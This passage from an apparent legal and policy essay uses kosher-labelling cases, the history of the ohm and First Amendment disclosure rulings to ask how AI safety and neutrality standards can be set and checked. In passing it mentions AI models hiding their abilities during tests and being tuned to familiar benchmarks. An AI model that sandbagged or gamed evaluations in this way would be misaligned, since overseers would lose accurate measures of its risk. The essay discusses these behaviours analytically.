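Finally, under the law, a shop supervised by a Conservative rabbi could safely call its food "kosher" only if the food met a standard that the rabbi did not hold. The Second Circuit concluded that the law advanced one branch of Judaism and inhibited the others.

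The groups that defended the law compared it with a ban on falsely advertising a product as approved by the Vatican, or a crucifix as 14-carat gold. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York thought the comparison weakened their case, because an official can check whether the Vatican approved something, or test the gold, without knowing any theology.

Supporters also made the practical argument that if "kosher" always means the strictest standard, every customer gets food that is at least as kosher as they need. Colb (2002) replied in *Why Kosher Fraud Statutes Aren't Kosher* that this treats other branches as lax versions of Orthodox Judaism, when they may have different beliefs about what Jewish law requires. Colb, a law professor with an Orthodox upbringing, also doubted that the kosher fraud law helped the strictest customers much. In her experience they wanted to know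 which rabbi had certified the food, which is a question of fact.

In February 2003 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear New York's appeal, according to an Associated Press report reproduced in the Pluralism Project's *Supreme Court Will Not Debate About Kosher Laws* (2003).

### New York's 2004 replacement

The Kosher Law Protection Act of 2004 does not define "kosher". It requires anyone who sells food as kosher to tell customers who made that judgement and on what basis. The Second Circuit's *Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats, Inc. v. Hooker* (2012) describes the main duties:

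- Packaged food sold as kosher must carry a kosher label, and a shop that also sells non-kosher food must put up a sign to that effect.
- Certifiers must register with the state. Those who certify food that is not prepackaged must also file a statement of their qualifications.
- Fresh meat and poultry sold as kosher must carry the words "soaked and salted" or "not soaked and salted".
- A shop that prepares kosher food must keep a logbook with the certifier's name and signature and the date and time of every visit.

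The shop must also display a certification form and file a copy with the state, which posts the forms online. The form states the certifier's affiliation and education and how often the certifier visits. The shop describes on it how it soaks and salts, and a shop that handles both kinds of food says whether it uses separate ovens, sinks and utensils. Inspectors may check that the information is accurate, and the state can fine a shop that breaks the rules.

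Soaking and salting come from Jewish law, but anyone can find out whether a butcher salted a piece of meat. An inspector can still check whether the shop did what it described, but can no longer judge whether that was enough to make the meat kosher.

The Yarmeisch family sued again. They argued that the labels favoured Orthodox Jews, who normally buy only labelled food, and that the power to check "any information" would let inspectors decide what was kosher. One inspector had allegedly told the shop that he was there to verify that its food was "acceptably kosher". State officials denied that inspectors had this authority, and nobody had cited the shop after the visit.

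The Second Circuit upheld the law. It did not define "kosher", so inspectors had no official standard to apply, and the judges read the power to check information as covering only the facts that shops and certifiers had filed. The advisory board no longer existed, and sellers could choose any certifier and follow any standard. The law also had a secular purpose, because people bought kosher food for many reasons and Jews reportedly made up less than 30% of the customers. The judges considered the burden on sellers minimal. However, they approved the registration of certifiers, the posted form and the logbook only indirectly, because the family did not challenge them.

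The family's best objection was that the label had become meaningless. If sellers may use any criteria they like, a shopper learns very little from the word "kosher". The judges replied that customers could look up the certifier and decide for themselves. That answer works for customers who know how rabbis' standards differ, but less well for someone who only wants to avoid shellfish. It also depends on how reliable private certifiers are, which the 2004 law does not settle.

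A similar form for Model M could name the outside testers, state their qualifications and who paid them, and give the dates and methods of their tests. An inspector could check every entry without forming a view on whether the risk was "very low". But the developer could choose undemanding testers and still fill in the form truthfully.

### Neutral principles

The 2004 law follows a method that the Supreme Court approved in *Jones v. Wolf* (1979). Members of a Presbyterian church in Macon, Georgia, had voted 164 to 94 to leave their national denomination, and both groups claimed the building. A court could not decide which group was more faithful to Presbyterian belief without deciding a religious question. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court allowed Georgia's judges to apply "neutral principles of law". They could read the deeds, the church's charter, the state's statutes and the denomination's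 constitution as they would read the papers of any other organisation. If one of those documents made ownership depend on a religious concept, the judges had to accept the church authorities' answer. The dissenters feared that this method would draw judges further into church disputes, and wanted them to defer to the denomination's own decision.

In the New Jersey case, the majority and Stein, who dissented, both cited *Jones v. Wolf*. Stein thought a settled kosher rule could serve as a neutral principle because an inspector would only have to apply it. The majority thought a principle was neutral only if nobody had to evaluate doctrine to use it. The majority's test is easier to apply because a judge doesn't first have to decide which religious rules are settled. Under either test, an inspector may ask whether the rabbi visited on the day recorded in the logbook.

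### Whether the kosher rulings still hold

The *Lemon* test is no longer good law. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled for a public school football coach who had prayed on the field after games. The majority wrote that the Court had long ago abandoned *Lemon*, and told judges to interpret the Establishment Clause in light of historical practices and understandings. The courts in both *Commack* appeals applied *Lemon*, so that part of their reasoning is out of date.

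The results probably survive, because the rule against preferring one denomination does not depend on *Lemon*. The Supreme Court applied that rule unanimously in *Catholic Charities Bureau v. Wisconsin Labor and Industry Review Commission* (2025). Wisconsin exempted church-controlled charities from its unemployment tax if they operated primarily for religious purposes. The state's highest court had refused the exemption to a group of Catholic charities because they served people of all faiths and did not try to teach them Catholicism. But Catholic teaching forbids using charity to win converts, and whether to preach while doing charitable work is a theological choice. The Supreme Court held that Wisconsin had distinguished between religions on theological grounds, so it applied strict scrutiny and ruled against the state.

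New York's old law drew a plainer line because it named the branch of Judaism whose rules would count. The Second Circuit did not need to decide whether strict scrutiny applied, because the law failed even the less demanding test. After *Catholic Charities*, a judge could reach the same result through *Larson*, as two of the judges in *Barghout* did. The Second Circuit's ruling has also been used outside *Lemon*, in *CompassCare v. Cuomo*, where a federal court quoted its phrase about taking sides "in a religious matter" while discussing when religious employers are immune from discrimination suits.

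New Jersey's broader argument is less secure. A state that enforced a religious rule on which every branch agreed would not be preferring one denomination, so *Larson* might not help a merchant who challenged the law. The merchant would have to rely instead on the cases, including *Jones v. Wolf*, that keep civil courts from interpreting religious doctrine. A state might also point to the long history of governments policing kosher fraud. But a 1915 law is late evidence of how people understood an amendment ratified in 1791, and the Court did not consider the Establishment Clause in *Hygrade*. The 2004 law looks safe under both the old approach and the new one, because it treats all sellers of kosher food alike and leaves questions of doctrine to them.

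### Disputes about science

None of these cases stops a state from taking sides in a scientific dispute, because the Establishment Clause applies only to religion. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination offered to prove that vaccines were ineffective and dangerous. The Supreme Court acknowledged that some doctors shared his view but upheld his conviction, because a legislature may choose between opposing medical theories.

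The kosher cases assume that a state may rely on secular professional expertise. The Supreme Court of New Jersey did not object to the state's boards of engineers, dentists and accountants, whose members qualify by professional training. It objected to a kosher advisory committee of ten rabbis, nine of them Orthodox, because the rules they helped to enforce called for religious expertise. The Establishment Clause can apply to a dispute about science when the state's motive is religious, as in *Epperson v. Arkansas* (1968), where the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on teaching evolution. A law on AI testing is unlikely to have a religious motive.

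A legislature could therefore require Model M to pass a particular hacking test even if many security experts thought the test worthless, and the developer could not defeat the law by citing *Commack v. Weiss*. Free-speech law may still limit what the state can make the developer say. But an AI regulator can use either of New York's two methods, setting the standard itself or requiring the developer to disclose whose standard it used.

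Disclosure works better for kosher food than for the risk of cyberattacks. A customer who distrusts the certifier can shop elsewhere, but a hospital that never bought Model M may still suffer an attack that the model made possible.

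## Choosing a standard: how technical and religious standards differ when checked

A regulator who is free to set a standard for AI must still choose one that inspectors can apply and that relates to safety. These are separate requirements, though people often treat them as one. New York's laboratory could measure the salt on a steak, but no measurement could show whether Orthodox or Conservative rabbis were right about kosher meat. With Model M the difficulty is reversed. Whether the model will contribute to a $1 billion cyberattack does not depend on what any authority decides, but nobody can measure the probability well.

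A technical standard is one whose correct application people can in principle test against observation. An authority within a tradition, rather than observation, determines the correct application of a doctrinal standard. Either kind of standard can be easy or hard to inspect.

| | The standard tracks something outside the authority that wrote it | The standard tracks only what the authority decided |
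|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors can measure compliance** | A wire coil sold as having a resistance of one ohm | A rule that worshippers cross themselves with three fingers |
| **Inspectors cannot measure compliance, at least for now** | "Very low" risk that Model M contributes to a $1 billion cyberattack | A rule that worshippers pray with sincere intention |

The top right cell causes the most confusion, because a number looks like evidence of objectivity. An inspector can count fingers without error and learn nothing about whether three is correct. Many useful conventions, such as driving on the left, also belong in that cell. An authority can settle those by choosing, since drivers only need everyone to do the same thing. Safety standards need more than agreement, because a whole industry can agree on a test that misses the danger.

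### How engineers settled the ohm

Technical disputes tend to narrow because both sides accept some of the same observations, make predictions that can fail, and can repeat each other's work. All three conditions held in the history of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance.

Telegraph engineers needed a common unit of electrical resistance to locate faults in long cables. In 1860 Werner Siemens proposed using the resistance of a column of mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science wanted a unit derived from length, mass and time, and in the mid-1860s it issued coils of wire meant to match it. In 1867 James Joule used the committee's unit to measure how much work it takes to heat a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. He got about 783 foot-pounds, but his earlier experiments with paddles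 had given 772.

Physicists in Germany and Denmark then remeasured the committee's unit. The American physicist Henry Rowland noted in 1878 that their results differed from the committee's by about 2%, in opposite directions. His own result put the unit 0.9% too low. In 1882 and 1883 Lord Rayleigh measured it at Cambridge by two different methods and got 98.65% and 98.68% of the intended value. An error of that size also explained most of Joule's discrepancy.

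Authority played a part in this, since an international conference in Paris voted in 1884 to define the ohm by a mercury column 106 centimetres long. But the vote could not determine how much resistance such a column had. Better measurements showed that the column was about 0.3% too short for the intended resistance, and a congress in Chicago changed the length to 106.3 centimetres in 1893. When laboratories gave up the mercury standard in 1948, it was wrong by about 0.05%. It took decades to nearly eliminate a 4% spread between competent physicists' results, even though they could repeat the experiment whenever they liked.

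### Why doctrinal disputes last

In 1653 Patriarch Nikon of Moscow told Russians to cross themselves with three fingers, as the Greeks did, instead of two. In 1666–67 a church council condemned those who refused. They became known as the Old Believers, and their successors still worship separately, although the Russian Orthodox Church withdrew the condemnations in 1971. The council settled the matter only for people who accepted its authority.

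Late in the nineteenth century, historians argued that the two-finger sign was the older Greek custom, which undercut Nikon's case. This evidence didn't reunite the two sides, because somebody still had to decide how much the age of a custom matters. The dispute over swordfish in Jewish law is similar. Swordfish have scales when young but lose them as adults. Biologists can describe those scales in full, but rabbis have to decide whether scales of that kind make the fish kosher.

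Some religious disputes end because believers persuade each other or stop caring. But when both sides care and neither gives way, no observation can produce a result that each side would have to explain, like Joule's 783 foot-pounds, so the dispute can end only in a ruling or a split.

### Where AI safety fits

The test results in a safety claim can already be checked in the way engineering results are, because two laboratories can run the same test and compare their counts. The validity of the tests and the level of risk are testable in principle but not yet in practice. For example, whether a model hides its abilities during tests is a fact about the model, and researchers may learn to detect it.

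The choice of a model's values is much closer to doctrine. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits on which the company has trained its models, including respect for traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints. A tester can check whether Claude has this trait, but no test could show that it should. The company also wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so someone has to decide which questions those are. A survey can establish whether experts agree about a vaccine, but not which moral disagreements deserve a balanced answer.

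A sceptic could go further and call most current AI safety standards doctrinal, likening a developer's finding of "low risk" to a ruling by clergy. Developers write, interpret and amend the frameworks themselves. Anthropic's staff used their judgement to set a test's threshold, then relied mainly on judgement once models became too capable for the tests. The catastrophe at issue has never happened, so neither optimists nor pessimists have had to explain a failed prediction.

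The sceptic is right about who decides at present but wrong about what they are deciding, because observations can count against a technical claim whatever the judge's outlook. METR did not need to share Anthropic's outlook to see that a survey whose lowest option was "below 50%" could not support "very low". Anthropic had to change its argument because of the test scores. A $1 billion attack carried out with Model M's help would count against its developer's claim however the developer interpreted its framework. The ohm was in a similar position in the 1870s, but any well-equipped physicist could get hold of a coil. Outsiders cannot examine most frontier models so freely, and until they can, technical disputes about AI will be slow to narrow. This reply does not cover the value judgements, where the sceptic is right.

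### The US order against "woke AI"

Governments have begun to set standards for what models may say. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models developed under two principles, and does not restrict private sales. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers to factual questions and an acknowledgement of uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

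Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the order's duty to be open about such judgements by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation), the model's specifications or its test results. A developer could therefore build partisan judgements into a model and still comply by disclosing them.

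Lawfare's *Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order* concludes that the order is probably constitutional because it specifies a product the government is buying. The analysis also separates two meanings of neutrality. No model can be entirely free of a viewpoint, since every choice of training data carries values with it, but a model can avoid pushing firm, unrequested opinions on contested issues, and most people could recognise one that does. A government could reasonably want this weaker kind of neutrality, though the order does not explicitly adopt it, and naming DEI as the example of a dogma suggests which opinions its drafters had in mind.

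Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the implementing guidance on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, materials that help people use the product, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, details of content filters, or the vendor's own bias tests (the memo's example is pairs of prompts on political topics). The memo sets no pass mark. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

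A government that makes neutrality mandatory and then collects documents about it has in effect written a disclosure rule. Merve Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, thinks the rule is weak because vendors evaluate themselves, the memo doesn't require independent testing, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable. She also points out that agencies kept using xAI's Grok after civil society groups sent the budget office examples of its conspiratorial and inflammatory output. A standard that doesn't define neutrality or set a threshold for passing leaves officials free to overlook one vendor and pursue another.

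By the autumn of 2026, two large federal buyers had taken different approaches. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause no longer includes the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models respond factually. The agency may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Contractors must also report any change that materially increases bias in a model's output within seven days, which will be hard to do without an agreed way to measure bias.

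Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the revision and told FedScoop that the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was, technically and contractually. Contractors must still hand over documents tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists them. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

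The Pentagon kept the original language. Its memo of 20 October makes compliance mandatory and supplies contract templates that officials can adapt to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump's 'truth-seeking'*). Contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*). Lyskawa (2026) warns in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply such broad wording unevenly and that this may deter smaller contractors. Under the same executive order, one agency now requires an effort to be neutral, while another requires neutrality itself.

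### China's question banks

China has gone much further in turning political doctrine into something an inspector can count. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, contains the current rules for public AI services and has been in force since 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it when they register AI services that can shape public opinion. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

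The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values", including inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, harming the national image, terrorism and pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

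An assessor tests a model in these steps:

1. Build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the rest, and update it every month.
2. Draw at least 1,000 questions at random and have people check the answers. Do the same with automated tools. At least 90% of answers must be free of all 31 risks.
3. Build two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should not.
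4. Draw at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden ones and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.

The 90% requirement is in the main text of the standard. The refusal figures and the sizes of the banks are in an appendix "for reference".

This is fairly good as a measurement. In a single draw of 1,000 questions, a model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 88% would pass only about 3% of the time, while one at 92% would pass about 99%. The limit on refusing permitted questions is also sensible, because without it a model could pass by refusing everything. The bank of permitted questions must include some about China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, so a model cannot avoid politics.

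The pass mark applies to the combined score for all risks. If 50 of 2,000 questions concern separatism, a model could get all 50 wrong and still score 97.5%. The standard also lets whoever builds the question bank choose the questions, so two assessors could test the same model on quite different questions.

This arithmetic does not make the political part of the standard technical. Graders have to judge whether an answer harms the national image, and if two of them disagree, they can only ask someone with authority over the phrase. Training could bring their agreement close to 100%, but they would be agreeing about what the authority wants. The political rules belong with the three-finger sign in the table because inspectors can measure them precisely, but nothing outside the authority can correct them. The same pass rate also covers gross scientific errors in medical advice, which observation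 can correct, so a reader cannot tell from "93%" which kind of standard the model failed.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

In November 2025 Anthropic, a private company, published a test intended to measure neutrality without using a government's definition. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Each pair contains the same sort of request from opposing sides, such as requests about Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. An AI grader compares the two answers. A model gets a low score for even-handedness if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

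Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, and two Claude models scored 95% and 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The method is still instructive, although these models are now old. Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the responses, so it checked a sample with other graders. GPT-5's grades matched Claude's on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%.

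High agreement shows that the graders applied the scoring rules consistently, but not that the rules capture neutrality. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one of the answers sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked, so the disagreement was partly about what "even-handed" means.

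Newer models did less well on a different test, in which the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and counted how often the answers contained arguments from only one side. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 43% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Even setting aside the difference in models, these results are compatible with Anthropic's, because a chatbot could write equally good essays for whichever side a user requested and still lean left on open questions. The Decoder also noted that two models argued against the death penalty although most Americans support it, which hints at yet another definition of neutrality, closeness to public opinion.

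Anthropic says that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. Its test covers mainly American politics and only single replies, and it gives every topic equal weight. The test can also conflict with truth-seeking, because the graders look for similar strength of evidence on both sides. On some questions the evidence is lopsided, and an honest model would lose marks. A federal agency that received a score of 89% from a vendor would learn something about the model, but it would have to decide for itself whether 89% was neutral enough, because neither the order nor the budget office's memo gives a figure.

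### Choosing between outcome, method and disclosure

A regulator can require a result, as China does with its pass rates. It can require certain work, as the General Services Administration loosely does with "reasonable efforts". Or it can require only that the developer publish what it did. The right choice depends mostly on where the standard falls in the table.

The regulator should require an outcome when inspectors can measure it before anyone is hurt and have good reason to think it tracks the harm. One candidate is a limit on how often Model M gives usable help to intruders. The regulator should keep the test questions secret and replace them often, because companies can tune a model to a familiar benchmark, as Hickok warns. It should also set a separate limit for each serious danger, so that a good score on harmless topics cannot hide a complete failure on a dangerous one.

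When a danger is real but nobody can yet measure it, requiring a method is usually better, if some evidence links that method to less harm. The rule should specify the work, such as four weeks of attacks on the safeguards by twenty outside testers, because "reasonable efforts" is as hard to audit as "robust safeguards". Methods in this field quickly become outdated, so the rule should expire on a fixed date, as the budget office's memo does, and the regulator should drop any step that finds nothing.

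Disclosure alone suits questions of value when its readers can act on it. For example, an agency that dislikes a chatbot's political instructions can buy a different one. Disclosure alone is a poor choice for risks that fall on third parties.

A legislature may generally settle a value question itself if the matter is secular, but it should define its terms using ones that judges already know. In October 2026 a federal judge in Maryland considered a different order, which bars contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities". As Arnold & Porter's *DEI-Fined* (2026) explains, the judge thought the phrase might well have violated the First Amendment on its own. The judge declined to block the order because it defined the phrase as "disparate treatment", a settled legal term for intentional discrimination. "Ideological neutrality" has no comparable legal definition.

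For Model M, a regulator might set a measured limit on how much usable help the model gives intruders, require a fixed programme of attacks on its safeguards by outside testers, and have the developer publish its estimate of the yearly risk with its reasons. The legislature would have to decide how much yearly risk the public should bear. It should write that figure into the law as its own decision, so that nobody later mistakes it for the testers' finding.

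## Requiring and punishing statements about disputed risks

A government that thinks Model M is dangerous can say so, because the First Amendment does not stop officials from giving the state's opinion. Requiring the developer to say so is harder, because a law that makes a company publish something regulates the company's speech. Even a duty to publish an estimate of the yearly risk, with reasons, may be unconstitutional. States have more freedom to punish false claims that a developer makes voluntarily, although they must still allow for honest disagreement among experts.

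### Three levels of review

Compelled disclosure is a legal duty to publish a given kind of statement. Judges test such duties at one of three levels of strictness. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) points out that the same duty's chances of being upheld can differ greatly depending on the level a judge chooses.

When a state tells a speaker what to say, it changes the content of the speech, so courts start with strict scrutiny, the same test they apply to laws that prefer one religious denomination. Few laws pass this test, which requires the state to use a less restrictive measure if one would serve its purpose.

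Commercial speech gets less protection. The Supreme Court usually defines it as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, though judges have also counted contract negotiations and product warnings. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state that regulates commercial speech must have a substantial interest, and its law must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary. The Court applied this test in *Central Hudson* (1980) when it struck down New York's ban on advertisements in which electricity companies encouraged people to use more power.

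Under the most lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), a state may compel a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The case concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure.

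Neither "purely factual" nor "uncontroversial" has a settled meaning. "Purely factual" excludes opinions, and judges have also used it to reject statements that are literally true but misleading. "Uncontroversial" could mean that nobody seriously disputes the statement, or that the statement does not draw the speaker into a political quarrel. Some judges would also limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, though Sokhansanj and Arnold describe this as a minority view.

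### Pregnancy centres, phones, crisps and weedkiller

California once required licensed clinics for pregnant women to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a telephone number. Clinics that opposed abortion sued, and in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four, although nobody disputed that the notice was accurate. The majority refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services, not the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

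California required unlicensed centres to announce that they had no medical licence, a plain fact about themselves. They also won, because the state had not shown that the notice was needed and had made it burdensome. A centre with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to add 29 words, in as many as 13 languages in some places. The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

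A year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld a warning about mobile phones. The city of Berkeley required shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a trouser or shirt pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The judges acknowledged that people disagreed about the danger. They applied *Zauderer* anyway, because the city had not forced shops to "take sides in a heated political controversy". (A district judge later blocked the ordinance because it conflicted with federal regulation of phones.)

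California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals on a state list of carcinogens. The list includes acrylamide, which forms when starchy foods such as potatoes are fried or roasted. Large doses cause cancer in laboratory animals, but studies of people who eat it have not established that it causes cancer in humans. The usual warning described it as "known to the State of California to cause cancer". In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order against new lawsuits to enforce the warning on food. The court reasoned that an ordinary shopper would think scientists knew acrylamide caused cancer in humans, when reputable scientists disagreed.

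The other chemical was glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, while the US Environmental Protection Agency and several other regulators thought it unlikely to be. California offered a longer warning that reported both views. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected that version as well, by two votes to one, because its overall message was still that glyphosate was dangerous, which most of the agencies did not believe.

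Scientists disagreed in all three cases, so disagreement alone cannot explain the results. The best explanation is that Berkeley's shops had to repeat a fact about a federal guideline, which was true whether or not the radiation hurt anyone, while the food and weedkiller companies had to convey the disputed conclusion. This explanation is imperfect. Judge Friedland dissented in the Berkeley case because she thought customers would take the notice to mean that carrying a phone in a pocket was unsafe, which the city had not tried to prove. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may simply be warier of disclosures that make a company's product look harmful.

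By this reasoning, a state could probably require Model M's developer to report that testers got usable help with 10 of 1,000 break-in requests, but a label calling the model "known to the State to endanger hospitals" would probably fail, as the acrylamide warning did.

### Reports that ask for a company's opinions

A developer's risk report is longer and more open-ended than a warning label. California has tried to compel similar reports from internet companies, and two decisions in 2024 show that such requirements can fail badly in court.

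In 2022 the state ordered large social media companies to report to its attorney general twice a year. They had to say whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how much of each they had removed. A company that left out or misrepresented something important risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., which owns X, sued, and the state defended the law as a transparency measure that did not require any company to adopt a policy on these subjects.

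In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith, writing for a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel, distinguished transparency about a company's rules, which might be commercial speech, from transparency about its opinions of those rules, which was not. To report what it counts as misinformation, a company has to take a position on posts about election fraud, for example. He reasoned that users' possible interest in those opinions did not make them commercial speech, because some users might also choose a platform by its managers' political affiliations, which a state could hardly treat as ordinary commercial information.

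The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the state did not claim that the requirement could survive it. Smith suggested narrower duties that might pass, such as requiring a company to disclose whether it moderates a category of content, without having to define the category, or to publish a sample of removed posts. The panel left open whether the state could require companies to publish their existing terms of service.

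*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, is closer to AI safety. California's law on children's online privacy and safety required businesses to report on how their services might expose children to harmful content, plan how to reduce the danger, and give the report to the attorney general on request. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the businesses had to "opine on" the risk and mitigate it. The judges held that forcing a company to speak to the government was compelled speech even if the reports were not meant for publication. A regulator of Model M therefore cannot avoid First Amendment scrutiny by keeping the developer's answers confidential.

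Litigation over the rest of the children's law continues. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a second injunction in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), and a year later the Ninth Circuit reversed part of it. According to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026), the judges found that NetChoice, a trade association, had not shown that its challenge to a requirement to estimate users' ages would probably succeed.

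A report on catastrophic risk differs in subject from the children's report, though a developer could argue that they are the same because both ask a company to identify dangers and explain what it will do about them. The children's report was about the danger of expression itself, which made the businesses act rather like censors, whereas a report on whether Model M can break into a hospital's network is about what a product can do.

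### xAI's case over training data

The first big test of an AI disclosure law concerns AB 2013, a California statute in force since the start of 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to build their systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and approximate size, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Elon Musk's xAI sued in federal court in Los Angeles and asked for an injunction, arguing that the statute compelled speech and was too vague to follow.

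Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. His opinion, excerpted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), first classifies the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare the models on the market. xAI had said California's real aim was to expose biased data and influence its models' output. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. The language about bias came from a labour federation that had backed the bill, and a customer might have non-political reasons for wanting to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

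Bernal then had to choose between the two easier tests, *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. He was inclined to see the summaries as purely factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and he applied *Central Hudson* instead. He was not persuaded by xAI's claim that the information might be worthless to consumers. Still, he thought later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the state had asked for more than it needed, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. On vagueness, he pointed out that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

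xAI appealed. In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, compared the summary to an ingredient label and asked for the *Zauderer* test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems and that transparency laws can loosen their hold. A Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on 18 November 2026. It appeared sceptical of xAI, as Atkins reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026), and the judges cited two recent rulings on drug prices and climate change.

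The drug case concerns an Oregon law that makes manufacturers report information about their prices. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld this requirement under intermediate scrutiny, according to the case summary in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. In its petition to the Supreme Court, the manufacturers' trade association complained that the ruling makes it easier for the government to justify any reporting requirement that is "product-specific" (PhRMA, 2026). If that is a fair account of the ruling, it helps California, because AB 2013 requires information about a particular product.

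On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's opinion on whether to take the drug manufacturers' case. The justices make such requests about a dozen times a term, out of thousands of petitions, according to Morgan's *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* (2026). Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has opposed compelled disclosure in other cases, but the request does suggest that the Court is interested. A ruling for the manufacturers could undermine the decisions that now protect AI disclosure laws.

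### The climate ruling and what it means for risk reports

The climate ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, matters most for AI safety because it separates records of what a company has done from predictions about what might happen. Business groups had challenged two California laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 would have required those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change.

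On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California collect figures on emissions from companies' own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority comparing these figures to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal lower returns. The judges applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted studies finding that mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

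The majority reached the opposite result on emissions from suppliers and customers. Those figures describe other people's conduct, so the majority did not regard them as commercial speech. Companies would have had to collect the data from others or estimate it from industry averages, and the majority thought neither method was accurate enough to justify requiring the reports. California could rely on voluntary reports or produce its own estimates.

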